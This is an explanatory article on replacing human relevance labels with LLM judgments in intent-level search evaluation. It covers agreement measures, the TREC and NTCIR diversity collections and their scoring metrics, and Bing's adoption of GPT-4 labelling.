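# Replacing human labels with LLM judgments in intent-level search evaluation: cost, agreement and when to trust the result

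## What an intent-level label is and how agreement between labellers is measured

Search evaluation measures how well a search system gives people what they were looking for. Since the 1960s, researchers have mostly done this with test collections, which contain a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels recording which documents are relevant to which query. The labels are harder to gather than the documents and queries. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes three traditional sources of labels. Professional assessors produce the best labels and cost the most. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheaper but make more mistakes. Click logs cost almost nothing but are noisy and biased.

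In recent years researchers have added a fourth source of labels, the large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions. An LLM can read a query and a document and return a grade within seconds. It is still uncertain which human labels it can replace, and for which decisions.

### One query, several intents

A query is the text a person types into a search box. An intent is one specific thing the person may want when typing it. *BloomIntent* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Hawaii honeymoon". One person wants to compare hotels, another wants to find things to do on the islands, and a third wants reviews by newlywed couples. A general search engine typically returns the same page to all of them.

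Suppose an evaluator grades two possible results pages against four such intents, giving 0 if a page fails the intent, 1 for partial success and 2 for full success. The grades here are invented.

| Intent behind "Hawaii honeymoon" | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hotels | 2 | 2 |
| Find things to do | 2 | 1 |
| Find a cheap package | 2 | 2 |
| Read reviews by couples | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

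Both pages average 1.5 out of 2, so a team that reads only the averages can't tell that the couple who wanted reviews got nothing from page A.

Each grade in the table is an intent-level label, a judgment of one document or results page against one intent. An ordinary relevance label is a judgment against the query as a whole, so the labeller has to guess what the searcher meant.

An assessor is a person who assigns labels, such as a subject expert, a crowd worker or a staff member at an evaluation campaign. An LLM judge is an LLM instructed, or "prompted", to assign the labels an assessor would. Gold labels are a small set of human labels that researchers trust enough to check other labels against. A run is one search system's ranked results for all the queries in an evaluation. Campaigns such as TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, collect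 runs from many teams and score them all with the same labels. In TREC, a topic is a query together with a description of what the searcher needs.

### The label count

The number of labels in an evaluation is a simple product:

labels = queries × intents per query × results per query × criteria × labellers per item

A modest hypothetical evaluation has 200 queries, the top ten results for each, one criterion (relevance) and three labellers per item. Without intents, it needs 200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 labels, which take 50 hours at 30 seconds each. With ten intents per query, it needs 60,000 labels and 500 hours. Using four criteria, as Choi and colleagues do (satisfaction, relevance, clarity and reliability), raises this to 240,000 labels and 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. If the search engine then changes, any new documents in its results will have no labels.

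Real projects run into the problem much sooner. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of Brazilian legal documents for which four expert auditors each graded the same 20 documents per query. Grading took about a month and produced at most 3,680 labels for the 46 released queries, on a single criterion and with no breakdown into intents. Labelling ten intents per query at the same pace would have taken most of a year. In a case study of 60 queries, Choi and colleagues' system generated many more than ten, about 65 per query.

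A team can reduce some of the factors. It can grade a results page as a whole, as Choi and colleagues do, which reduces the results-per-query factor to one. However, the grade then does not show which results were responsible for it. The team can also use one labeller per item, which is common at TREC, but then it cannot measure how far labellers disagree. An intent-level evaluation still needs labels for each intent, which is the main reason for turning to an LLM judge.

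### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

Before trusting an LLM judge, a team compares the judge's labels with gold labels for the same items. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items whose two labels match. Table 1 shows 100 invented cases in which an assessor and an LLM judge each decided whether a page satisfied an intent.

| Table 1 | Judge: satisfied | Judge: unsatisfied | Total |
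|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: satisfied | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Assessor: unsatisfied | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 cases, or 70%. Some of that agreement would have occurred even if both had labelled blindly. Cohen's κ (kappa) takes this into account:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, if each labeller assigned "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" at random in the same proportions as before. The assessor chose "satisfied" half the time and the judge 60% of the time. By chance they would both choose "satisfied" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and both choose "unsatisfied" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so pe is 0.50. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

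In Table 2 the two labellers decide whether single documents are relevant to an intent, and relevant documents are rare.

| Table 2 | Judge: relevant | Judge: non-relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: relevant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Assessor: non-relevant | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement has risen from 70% to 90%, but κ is hardly higher than before. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The judge found only five of the ten documents that the assessor thought relevant. A judge that labelled every document non-relevant would also reach 90% agreement here, but its κ would be 0.

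This matters a good deal for intent-level labels. A page of ten results for "Hawaii honeymoon" may hold one review by a couple, so nearly all the results are non-relevant to the reviews intent, and high raw agreement on their labels is close to meaningless.

κ has a weakness of its own in the same situation. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators put 53, 57 and 51 of the trials under "individual". They agreed 84% of the time, and κ was 0.04, with a confidence interval running from −1 to 1. With so few exceptions to the rule, κ carried almost no information.

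Zec and colleagues recommend replacing κ with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and came out at 0.88 on the same data. That advice is doubtful for search, because AC1 is 0.88 for Table 2 and slightly higher, at 0.89, for the useless judge that labels everything non-relevant. When the rare label is the one that matters, a team is better off publishing the whole table, or at least the share of relevant documents that the judge found.

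Writers often describe κ in words, calling 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". These bands come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who based them on their own opinion. The bands would put Tables 1 and 2 in different classes, although their κ values differ by only 0.04.

### Graded labels: weighted κ and Krippendorff's α

Many evaluations use grades instead of yes or no. Ordinary κ counts every disagreement as equally bad, so confusing "irrelevant" with "partly relevant" costs as much as confusing "irrelevant" with "fully relevant". Weighted κ fixes this by attaching a cost to each disagreement:

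weighted κ = 1 − (observed cost of disagreement) / (cost to expect by chance)

With quadratic weights, the most common choice, the penalty is the square of the distance between the grades, so an error of one grade has a penalty of 1 and an error of two grades has a penalty of 4.

In a hypothetical example, an assessor grades 100 documents from 0 to 2, giving 40 zeros, 20 ones and 40 twos. Two LLM judges each match the assessor on 80 documents and give each grade as often as the assessor does. The first judge's errors are all between neighbouring grades (it grades ten of the zeros as ones and ten of the ones as zeros). The second judge grades ten of the zeros as twos and ten of the twos as zeros. Ordinary κ is 0.69 for both judges, but quadratic weighted κ is 0.88 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

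Krippendorff's α (alpha) has the same general form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of labellers and tolerates missing labels, which helps when an LLM judge occasionally returns unreadable output. In its ordinal version, the distance between two grades depends on how many labels fall between them, so a disagreement that skips over a heavily used grade counts as larger.

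α also differs from κ in how it estimates chance. Cohen's κ uses each labeller's own proportions, while α pools everyone's labels. A judge that is consistently more generous or stricter than the assessor therefore tends to score lower on α than on κ. Rahmani and colleagues collected a set of labels from an LLM judge that never once assigned the top grade, "perfectly relevant". On the question of whether a passage deserved that grade, the judge's κ was 0.00 and its α was −0.04.

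Recent work has moved towards using α for graded labels. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) uses ordinal α as its main measure of label agreement, along with a yes/no version, and tests differences between methods topic by topic.

κ also depends on the grading scale. The judge with the highest κ in Rahmani and colleagues' comparison reached 0.29 on four grades and 0.42 when they merged the three upper grades into one. Two judges with the same κ are therefore not necessarily equally good if one was measured on two grades and the other on four.

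### Orderings: Kendall's τ

Often nobody needs the labels as such. A team wants to know which of several search systems is best, and for that it compares orderings. Kendall's τ (tau) takes every pair of systems and checks whether two sets of labels put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five systems make ten pairs. If one pair is ordered differently under human and LLM labels, Kendall's τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings give −1. When there are no ties, the share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are swapped.

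That figure of 0.9 has become something of a standard. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, trace it to an experiment in which a second group of people relabelled documents from TREC-6, a 1990s evaluation campaign. The new labels ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the official labels (τ = 0.90), although κ between the two sets of labels was only 0.52. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest 0.9 as the minimum τ that LLM labels should reach before they replace human ones.

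A high τ can overstate how well an LLM judge ranks strong systems, because very weak systems are easy to tell from good ones and every easy pair raises τ. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 systems in which the LLM judge UMBRELA had reached τ = 0.89 against human labels. When they dropped the 15 weakest systems, τ fell to 0.84. Among the remaining 60, LLM and human labels ranked about 8% of pairs, or roughly 140, in opposite orders. One system scored 0.81 with LLM labels and 0.63 with human ones. For a team choosing between two strong systems, agreement on how to rank the strong systems matters much more than agreement on the weakest ones.

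### Three levels of agreement

Agreement between labels can be measured for single labels, queries or whole systems, and a judge can agree well at one level and poorly at another.

For single labels, κ and α measure whether the judge gave a document or page the same grade as the assessor for a given intent. For a single query, researchers check whether the two sets of labels lead to the same conclusion, such as which of several systems answered it best. They can also compute τ within one results page to see whether a person and an LLM would put its documents in the same order, as in *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025). For whole systems, scores are averaged over all queries, and τ compares the resulting rankings of systems.

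Agreement is usually higher on the order of systems than on single labels. Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of LLM labels with human labels for one TREC collection. Agreement on single labels was poor, with κ between 0.06 and 0.29, while τ for the order of systems was between 0.83 and 0.95.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) also reports agreement at the middle level, that of the single topic, for systems that write answers from the documents they retrieve. Over all topics, a fully automatic method and a method with human labellers ranked the runs almost identically (τ = 0.887). Within topics, τ averaged 0.490, which means that the two methods ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs of runs differently. The paper calls the automatic method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

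Agreement also depends on the score used to rank the systems. Fernandes and colleagues found that LLM labels often ranked 15 systems in nearly the same order as human labels did (τ above 0.90) when the score gave more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. LLM labels were less reliable when the score only counted relevant documents in the top ten.

This pattern is awkward for intent-level evaluation, which is useful mainly because it can identify a single failing intent, such as reviews for "Hawaii honeymoon". That finding may rest on one label, and LLM judges agree with people least on individual labels.

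### Why some errors average out

Averaging many labels gives a more accurate result than a single label only if the labelling errors are unrelated to what the team is comparing. Suppose system A satisfies 60 of 100 intents and system B satisfies 50. An LLM judge that gets one label in five wrong, at random, for both systems will on average mark 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 56 intents as satisfied for A and 50 for B. The gap shrinks, but A is still ahead. Now suppose a biased judge labels everything correctly except that it passes 30% of B's failures, perhaps because B's results repeat the words of the query. This judge makes fewer mistakes, but it marks 60 intents as satisfied for A and 65 for B, so B wrongly comes out ahead.

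| | System A | System B | Labels correct | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60 | 50 | | |
| Careless judge | 56 | 50 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Biased judge | 60 | 65 | 92.5% | 0.85 |

The judge with the much higher κ picks the wrong system. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports that Carterette and Soboroff found the same problem with human assessors, whose systematic errors can change the ranking of systems even when label agreement stays high.

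More labels can correct the careless judge's ranking but not the biased judge's. With 100 labels per system, chance moves each of the careless judge's counts by about five points, enough to hide the gap between A and B. With 10,000 labels, the noise falls to about half a point and the right order shows clearly. The biased judge's noise also shrinks, but this only makes its wrong ranking look more certain. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this argument about tests of LLM products in general. A judge's errors only rescale the measured difference if it is equally accurate on the old and new versions of a product, but the difference can change sign if its accuracy differs between versions. A team can correct this only with outside information, such as the few human labels used in Amazon's PRECISE method.

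A bias that affects all systems equally does less damage to their ranking. One of the judges that Rahmani and colleagues tested graded 2,213 of 4,423 passages "highly relevant", while human assessors gave that grade to 808. Its agreement with the human labels was κ = 0.18, but its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at τ = 0.95. Its labels would be fine for choosing the best system, but would give a badly wrong estimate of the share of searches that succeed.

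### The human ceiling

All of these comparisons treat the assessor's label as the right answer, but a second assessor would often have given a different one. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight retrieval researchers relabel part of a well-known TREC collection from 2019, with two people on each topic. κ between human labellers ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 on four grades and from 0.28 to 0.47 on two. On this collection, an LLM judge with a κ of 0.4 on two grades would agree with a person about as well as people agree with each other, although that κ would look mediocre in isolation.

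Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the query. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or to a film. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one labeller imagined the searcher as a patient's worried sibling and another imagined someone with medical training, and their grades agreed barely better than chance. Writing down the intent should remove this kind of disagreement, which is an argument for intent-level labels.

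Labellers who judge against the same intent can still disagree. Two of Parry and colleagues' labellers both read "is cdg airport in main paris" as a request for the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, but they disagreed about passages that mentioned the airport only in passing. Choi and colleagues gave three trained evaluators explicit intents to judge against, and the evaluators split two to one on 44% of the relevance labels, 39% of the reliability labels and 45% of the clarity labels.

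An LLM judge's agreement with human labels therefore needs to be compared with human-human agreement on the same items, using the same scale and statistic. A human figure from another dataset is not a valid substitute, because κ varies with the mix of labels and the number of grades. Human-human κ was 0.80 in the data behind *Judge's Verdict* (2025), so a judge at 0.45 would be far below human agreement there but close to it on Parry and colleagues' collection.

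*Judge's Verdict* computes κ between the LLM and each of three people, averages the results, and compares that average with κ among the people. It also treats the LLM as a fourth member of the group and checks whether its agreement lies within one standard deviation of the human average. With three people, that standard deviation is a rough estimate, and the test is easier to pass when agreement varies widely within the group.

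A comparison can favour an LLM judge if it sets the judge's agreement with a majority vote against the annotators' agreement with each other. A majority of three is more consistent than any one person, so a fourth annotator of the same quality should agree with the majority more often than with an individual. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, three annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.64 to 0.68, and OpenAI's model o3 agreed with their majority vote at 0.65. The paper describes o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and keeps human labels as its ground truth.

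An LLM judge that agrees with human labellers as well as they agree with each other may still be a worse basis for decisions than those labellers. Parry and colleagues found that the ranking of systems changed little under the new labels (τ between 0.88 and 0.90) despite the low κ. They had divided the topics among eight people, so each person's biases affected only some topics and were partly cancelled out by the others'. A single LLM judge usually labels every topic, so any bias it has affects the whole evaluation.

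## TREC and NTCIR: human labels for every intent

People made the first large sets of intent-level labels by hand. In 2009 TREC added a diversity task to its Web Track and ran it every year until 2012. NTCIR, a similar campaign run by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, followed in 2011 with its INTENT task and later with IMine. Both campaigns gave search systems short, vague queries and asked for ranked lists that served as many intents as possible near the top. To score those lists, the organisers needed labels for each document against each intent. Researchers still use the metrics that these tasks made popular, so an LLM judge's labelling errors now affect the same metrics.

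### Subtopics from search logs

TREC's first 50 topics came from 200 queries of medium popularity that the organisers sampled from a commercial search engine's January 2009 log (Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*). They avoided very popular queries such as "ebay", which usually have one obvious destination, and very rare ones, which might contain personal information.

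For each query, an algorithm found other queries that people tended to type in the same session, then did the same for each query it found. It linked any two queries that had led to clicks on the same web address, dropped any query with no chain of links back to the original, and grouped the rest into clusters. NIST staff referred to these clusters when writing the subtopics. For "the current", eight overlapping clusters became four subtopics: a Minnesota public radio programme, newspapers in New Jersey and Hartford, and a magazine in San Antonio. Topics had between three and eight subtopics, with an average of 4.9, or about 245 in all.

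TREC divided its topics into ambiguous and faceted queries. An ambiguous query such as "the current" has unrelated meanings, and the organisers assumed that a person who wants one has no use for the others. A faceted query such as "volvo" has one main meaning but several aspects, including reviews of one model, lorries for sale, dealers and spare parts. A person looking for one of these might also want another. TREC scored both types the same way.

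Participants saw only the queries. After they submitted their runs, NIST assessors read the retrieved documents and gave each one a yes-or-no label for each subtopic it might satisfy. In 2011 the track moved to more obscure queries, and assessors judged the top 25 documents of every run. They also began giving graded labels, which the organisers converted to yes or no for scoring (Clarke, Craswell and colleagues, 2011, *Overview of the TREC 2011 Web Track*). Over the task's four years, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) count 198 labelled queries and 22,084 documents relevant to at least one subtopic, in *When Greedy Is Sorting*.

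### Clusters and votes at NTCIR

*Overview of the NTCIR-9 INTENT Task* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) describes how the organisers built intents from participants' submissions. The organisers chose 100 Chinese and 100 Japanese queries. For each query, research teams submitted ranked lists of more specific queries, and the organisers pooled the top 20 from every list. Each pool went to one assessor, who sorted it into groups of queries with the same meaning and wrote a short description of each group. These groups became the intents after the organisers reviewed them.

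Ten assessors then voted on whether each intent was important. The votes became a weight, meant as the probability that a person typing the query has that intent:

weight of intent i = (votes for i + 0.5) / (sum of votes + 0.5 over all intents)

Each intent gets an extra half vote so that an intent with no votes still has a weight above zero. If three intents receive 9, 5 and 0 votes, their weights are 9.5/15.5 = 0.61, 5.5/15.5 = 0.35 and 0.5/15.5 = 0.03.

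These weights are probably flatter than real demand. Each assessor could call any number of intents important, so an intent with all ten votes weighs only seven times as much as one with a single vote (10.5 against 1.5). Clicks can be far more uneven. *Constructing a Test Collection with Multi-Intent Queries* (Song, Qi and colleagues, 2010) estimated weights from four months of search logs. For the query "TREC", the Texas Real Estate Commission had a weight of 0.684 and the Text Retrieval Conference 0.0065, about a hundred times less.

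The number of intents depended heavily on who did the sorting and what the teams had submitted. The Chinese topics had 9.2 intents on average and the Japanese topics 10.9, and one topic had 24. "Mozart" was a topic in both languages, with six intents in Chinese, including his biography and concerts, and more than 20 in Japanese, including separate entries for *Don Giovanni*, *Figaro* and the Turkish March.

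For the second round, INTENT-2, the organisers kept at most nine intents per topic, since a first page of results has room for only about ten links. Sakai, Dou and colleagues give the details in *Overview of the NTCIR-10 INTENT-2 Task*. IMine and its successor kept the method of clustering submitted subtopics and voting on them. In the 2013 slides *From INTENT2 to INTENT3*, the organisers Liu, Song and colleagues call clustering and voting "rather difficult even for organizers and professional assessors".

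### What the labels cost and how far assessors agreed

The TREC overviews for 2009 and 2011 and the two INTENT overviews give no assessor hours, pay or agreement statistic for the label that matters most here, one document judged against one subtopic. Sakai and colleagues mention budget limits without giving a sum. They do report agreement on a different task, in which five assessors tagged each intent as "navigational" (the person wants one particular site) or "informational". Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two labellers, was 0.49 for the Chinese intents and 0.21 for the Japanese ones.

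The NTCIR grades can be used to partly measure agreement on relevance. Two assessors independently graded each pooled document against each intent, giving 2 for highly relevant, 1 for relevant and 0 for non-relevant. The organisers added the two grades, so the final scale runs from 0 to 4. A final grade of 1 always means that one assessor judged the document relevant to the intent and the other judged it non-relevant. The INTENT-2 overview lists the number of labels at each grade for both rounds, so these splits can be counted.

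| Collection | Topics | Intents | Document–intent pairs graded 1 to 4 | Pairs graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTENT, Chinese | 100 | 917 | 23,571 | 12,196 (52%) |
| INTENT, Japanese | 100 | 1,091 | 19,841 | 8,222 (41%) |
| INTENT-2, Chinese | 97 | 615 | 14,769 | 6,667 (45%) |
| INTENT-2, Japanese | 95 | 582 | 9,744 | 3,824 (39%) |

Over both rounds, 67,925 pairs were judged relevant or highly relevant by at least one assessor, and in 30,909 of these (46%) the other assessor judged the pair non-relevant. The true share is probably higher, because a final grade of 2 can also come from one "highly relevant" and one "non-relevant" judgment. These figures leave out the pairs that both assessors rejected, so they can't be used to calculate κ. Like Choi and colleagues' evaluators, these assessors worked from written intents and still often disagreed.

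The nearest published figure for judging time comes from outside both campaigns. For their own collection of 50 ambiguous queries, Song and Qi's group hired seven students, who spent 543 hours in total judging about 248 documents per query, or roughly 2.6 minutes per document. The students ticked every intent that a document served and could add new ones, which raised the average number of intents per query from 5.8 to 15.8. Dividing the time per document by those two counts gives an average of roughly 10 to 27 seconds for each decision about one document and one intent.

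An assessor who has read a page can check it against several intents, so the hours probably grow more slowly than the number of labels. The students spent another 529 hours matching clicked pages to intents for the weights, which brings the total to about six months of full-time work for one person. Each query had a single assessor, so there is no agreement figure for this collection either.

### From intent labels to a score

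Subtopic recall is the simplest of the four scores. It is the share of intents that have at least one relevant document in the top k results:

subtopic recall at k = intents covered by the top k / all intents of the query

NTCIR calls it intent recall, or I-rec. It has no intent weights, and a second document for the same intent adds nothing.

α-nDCG gives a repeat some credit, but less each time. The gain of the document at rank k is a sum over the intents it is relevant to:

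gain(k) = sum over those intents of (1 − α)^c

where c is the number of higher-ranked documents that were already relevant to the same intent. TREC set α to 0.5, so the first document for an intent earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. Dividing each gain by log2(k + 1) reduces the credit for lower ranks, and adding up the results gives the unnormalised score, α-DCG. The final step is to divide by the α-DCG of the best possible ranking, which puts α-nDCG between 0 and 1. TREC counted all subtopics equally, but the formula can multiply each intent's share by a weight, as Zhu, Lan and colleagues (2015) do in *Structural Learning of Diverse Ranking*.

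ERR-IA, short for intent-aware expected reciprocal rank, starts from a simple picture of a reader. The reader has one intent, works down the list, and stops at the first document that satisfies them. The score is the expected value of 1 divided by the stopping rank, averaged over the intents according to their weights:

ERR-IA = sum over intents i of wᵢ × sum over ranks k of (1/k) × sᵢ(k) × [chance that no higher document satisfied i]

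Here wᵢ is the weight of intent i, and sᵢ(k) is the probability that the document at rank k satisfies a reader with that intent. With yes/no labels, sᵢ(k) is 0.5 for a relevant document and 0 for any other. A second relevant document therefore counts half as much as the first, as in α-nDCG with α = 0.5. The two scores differ mainly in how fast credit falls with rank. At rank 10 a document keeps 10% of its credit under ERR-IA and 29% under α-nDCG. TREC made ERR-IA its main diversity score in 2010 and kept it in 2011, again with equal weights.

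D#-nDCG (pronounced "D-sharp") is the NTCIR score. It first gives each document a "global gain", the sum of its grades for all intents, each multiplied by the intent's weight. In an example that Sakai and colleagues give for the query "the beatles rock band", the intent "history" has a weight of 0.16. A page with grade 2 for history alone has a global gain of 0.32. A page with grade 1 for history and grade 1 for another intent of weight 0.13 has a gain of 0.29. D-nDCG discounts these gains by rank and divides the sum by that of the ideal ranking. Then:

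D#-nDCG = 0.5 × I-rec + 0.5 × D-nDCG

D-nDCG has no penalty for repetition, so ten good pages on the most popular intent can score well on it. Only the I-rec half gives extra credit for covering new intents.

| Score | Intent weights | Second relevant document for the same intent |
|---|---|---|
| Subtopic recall | None | No credit |
| α-nDCG | Equal at TREC, other weights possible | Half credit when α = 0.5 |
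| ERR-IA | Equal at TREC, other weights possible | Half credit with yes/no labels |
| D#-nDCG | From assessors' votes | Full credit in D-nDCG, none in I-rec |

The choice of intent weights can change which system scores higher. Song and Qi's group compared two search engines on the query "midweek" using another intent-weighted score, MAP-IA. With equal weights, the second engine scored slightly higher than the first, 0.0159 to 0.0139. With weights based on clicks, the first engine scored 0.0331 and the second 0.0004, because only the first had returned a page for the intent that carried 82% of the weight.

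### How far one wrong label moves a score

For example, a query might have three equally weighted intents, A, B and C, and a system might return three documents. The first covers A and B, the second covers A, and the third covers C. With α = 0.5, the unnormalised score (α-DCG) is 2.82.

| Rank | Intents covered | Gain | Gain / log2(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | A (repeat) | 0.5 | 0.32 |
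| 3 | C | 1 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 2.82 |

Suppose that a labeller wrongly credits the second document with C as well, perhaps because it mentions C in passing. Its gain rises to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which contributes 0.95 at rank 2. The third document now repeats C, so its gain falls to 0.5, which contributes 0.25 at rank 3. The total increases by about 14% to 3.20, and subtopic recall at rank 2 rises from 2/3 to 1.

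The same wrong label can also change which system scores higher. Suppose a second system returns the same three documents but puts the third one, the only document that really covers C, at rank 2. Its readers reach C sooner, so it should score higher, and with correct labels it does, by 2.88 to 2.82. With the wrong label it scores lower, by 3.13 to 3.20.

Normalising doesn't correct the error if these three are the only relevant documents. With correct labels, the second system has the ideal ranking and scores 1.00, while the first scores 0.98. The wrong label swaps these scores and also reverses the systems' order under ERR-IA.

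One such mistake barely changes an average over 50 topics, but a judge that regularly credits passing mentions would favour systems that return pages touching on every intent.

Intents without relevant documents are another weak point. At TREC in 2009, assessors found no relevant document for 18.1% of the subtopics, and only half of the topics had a relevant document for every subtopic. The scoring program skips empty subtopics. Suppose a topic has five subtopics, one of them empty. A system that covers the other four has a subtopic recall of 4/4. If a lenient judge accepts a single document for the empty subtopic, that subtopic counts, and every such system that didn't return the document drops to 4/5.

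### Finding the ideal ranking

Normalising α-nDCG requires the best possible ranking. Sorting can't find it, because the value of each document depends on the documents above it. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance quickly. NIST's scoring program instead approximates the best ranking greedily, filling each rank with whichever remaining document adds the most at that point.

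Liu, Chen and Yan show that the greedy shortcut can fail with only three documents. Intents x and y have weight 1, and intents z and w have weight 0.8. Document 1 covers x and y, document 2 covers x and z, and document 3 covers y and w. The shortcut starts with document 1, which has the largest gain, and must then repeat x or y, so it scores 2.82 after two ranks. Starting with documents 2 and 3 covers all four intents and scores 2.94. An ideal score that is too low makes every system look slightly better than it is.

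Liu, Chen and Yan then asked how much this had mattered at TREC. They proved that the greedy method is exact when no document serves more than one intent, which is true of 20 of the 198 queries. For the others they computed an upper limit on the ideal score. The greedy value reached that limit in 169 queries, so the method was exact in at least 189 of the 198. The largest possible error in any query was 1.65%. The top system stayed the same in all eight groups of runs they compared, and 1,069 of 1,074 pairs of runs were certain to keep their order. The greedy method is therefore accurate enough for past TREC results, and a single wrong label can cause a larger error.

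D-nDCG avoids the problem because a document's global gain doesn't depend on the documents ranked above it. Sorting by global gain therefore gives the ideal ranking.

### What limited these collections

TREC had 50 topics a year and NTCIR had about 100 per language, which is enough to show large differences between systems. In 2009 one of the TREC organisers submitted the queries to a commercial search engine and kept only the results in the smaller of the track's two collections. This baseline scored 0.369 on α-nDCG at rank 10, while the best participant on that collection scored 0.282.

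In the INTENT-2 task of listing a query's subtopics, two English runs had to differ by about 0.13 in D#-nDCG for a significance test on 50 topics to separate them. The ten best runs were within 0.03 of each other, so the test could not separate them. In Chinese and Japanese, with about 100 topics, the required difference was 0.08 to 0.09.

A second limit was the fixed list of subtopics. TREC settled its subtopics before judging began and described them as representative, not exhaustive. An assessor who found a page for a missing intent had nowhere to record it. Song and Qi's group cite the TREC query "kcs", whose subtopics left out King's College School, so pages about the school counted as irrelevant to every subtopic.

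In their own collection, the starting list for the query "TREC" had four intents from Wikipedia, and the assessors added 20 more. One of these, the Tennessee Real Estate Commission, was the second most popular intent. The group also ranked 100 simulated result lists using the short and the long lists of intents. With equal weights, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.18. The simulated lists were random shuffles of the same search results, so they were close in quality and easy to reorder. The rankings of real systems would probably have changed less.

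Letting assessors add intents freely can also produce duplicates. Several of the 20 additions for "TREC" seem to describe the same equestrian sport in different words. If all intents have equal weight, each duplicate increases that sport's share of the score. Any method that generates long lists of intents automatically, as BloomIntent does, must also handle duplicates.

The third limit was unjudged documents. Assessors read only the pool, the merged top results of the submitted runs, and the scoring treats everything else as non-relevant. A later system that finds good pages outside the pool gets no credit for them. Sakai and colleagues warn that the first Chinese INTENT collection isn't reusable because it underestimates runs that didn't contribute to the pool. Even participating teams could be affected. The organisers of the first INTENT task overlooked three Japanese runs from National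 Taiwan University, could not arrange further judging, and left the runs out of the results.

For INTENT-2, the organisers raised the pool depth from 20 to 40 documents per run. The number of relevant documents still fell because fewer teams took part. Chinese document-ranking runs dropped from 24 to 12, and Japanese ones from 15 to 8. TREC's Web Track also shrank, from 26 groups in 2009 to 16 in 2011.

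Within these limits, the labels supported comparisons between systems that took part in the same round. The INTENT-2 organisers could say that diversified rankings significantly outperformed a plain baseline, but the 2013 slides list it as unknown whether ordinary users are more satisfied with diversified results.

New collections of this kind remain expensive to build. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses seven existing ones and fills in many of the missing labels with an LLM.

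## Bing: replacing crowd workers with GPT-4

At TREC and NTCIR, people made every intent label, and a round covered 50 to 100 topics per language. A commercial search engine needs labels for far more queries, in many languages, and needs new ones whenever its results change. Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on crowd workers for these labels for many years. From late 2022, it used a large language model, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline metrics, which are scores computed from labels without involving live users. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes the change.

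Bing's labels are ordinary relevance labels, not intent-level ones. The paper is still useful for intent-level evaluation because it compares the costs of human and LLM labels and tests the LLM separately on ranking systems and finding weak queries.

### Gold labels from the people who searched

Under the old process, Microsoft used interviews, feedback and clicks to learn what searchers wanted, and wrote guidelines from the findings. Trusted workers applied the guidelines to produce reference labels, and Microsoft checked crowd workers against those. Some crowd workers made mistakes and some cheated, but the hardest errors to fix were misunderstandings that all the workers shared. For example, people who type a website's name usually want that site. If no worker realises this, the search engine gets no credit for returning the site, and buying more labels doesn't fix the error.

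The new process starts with gold labels from real searchers. Employees and contractors tag results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches, and members of the public also send feedback. They do so at or near the moment of searching, with the whole results page in view, and Microsoft also records what they needed. Microsoft then uses the tags to derive pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. At the time of the paper, it had about 2.5 million pairs in about ten languages, from about fifty countries.

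Microsoft then tries different models and prompts on these queries, keeps the combination that most often scores the preferred result higher, and uses it to label everything else. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the recently labeled results, and a specialist team investigates any shift in how often or in what way they disagree with the LLM. Large shifts are rare, and the team has sided with the LLM about as often as with the assessors. Bing also regularly relabels a fixed set of queries. Those labels should stay the same from day to day, so a change points to a fault in the system.

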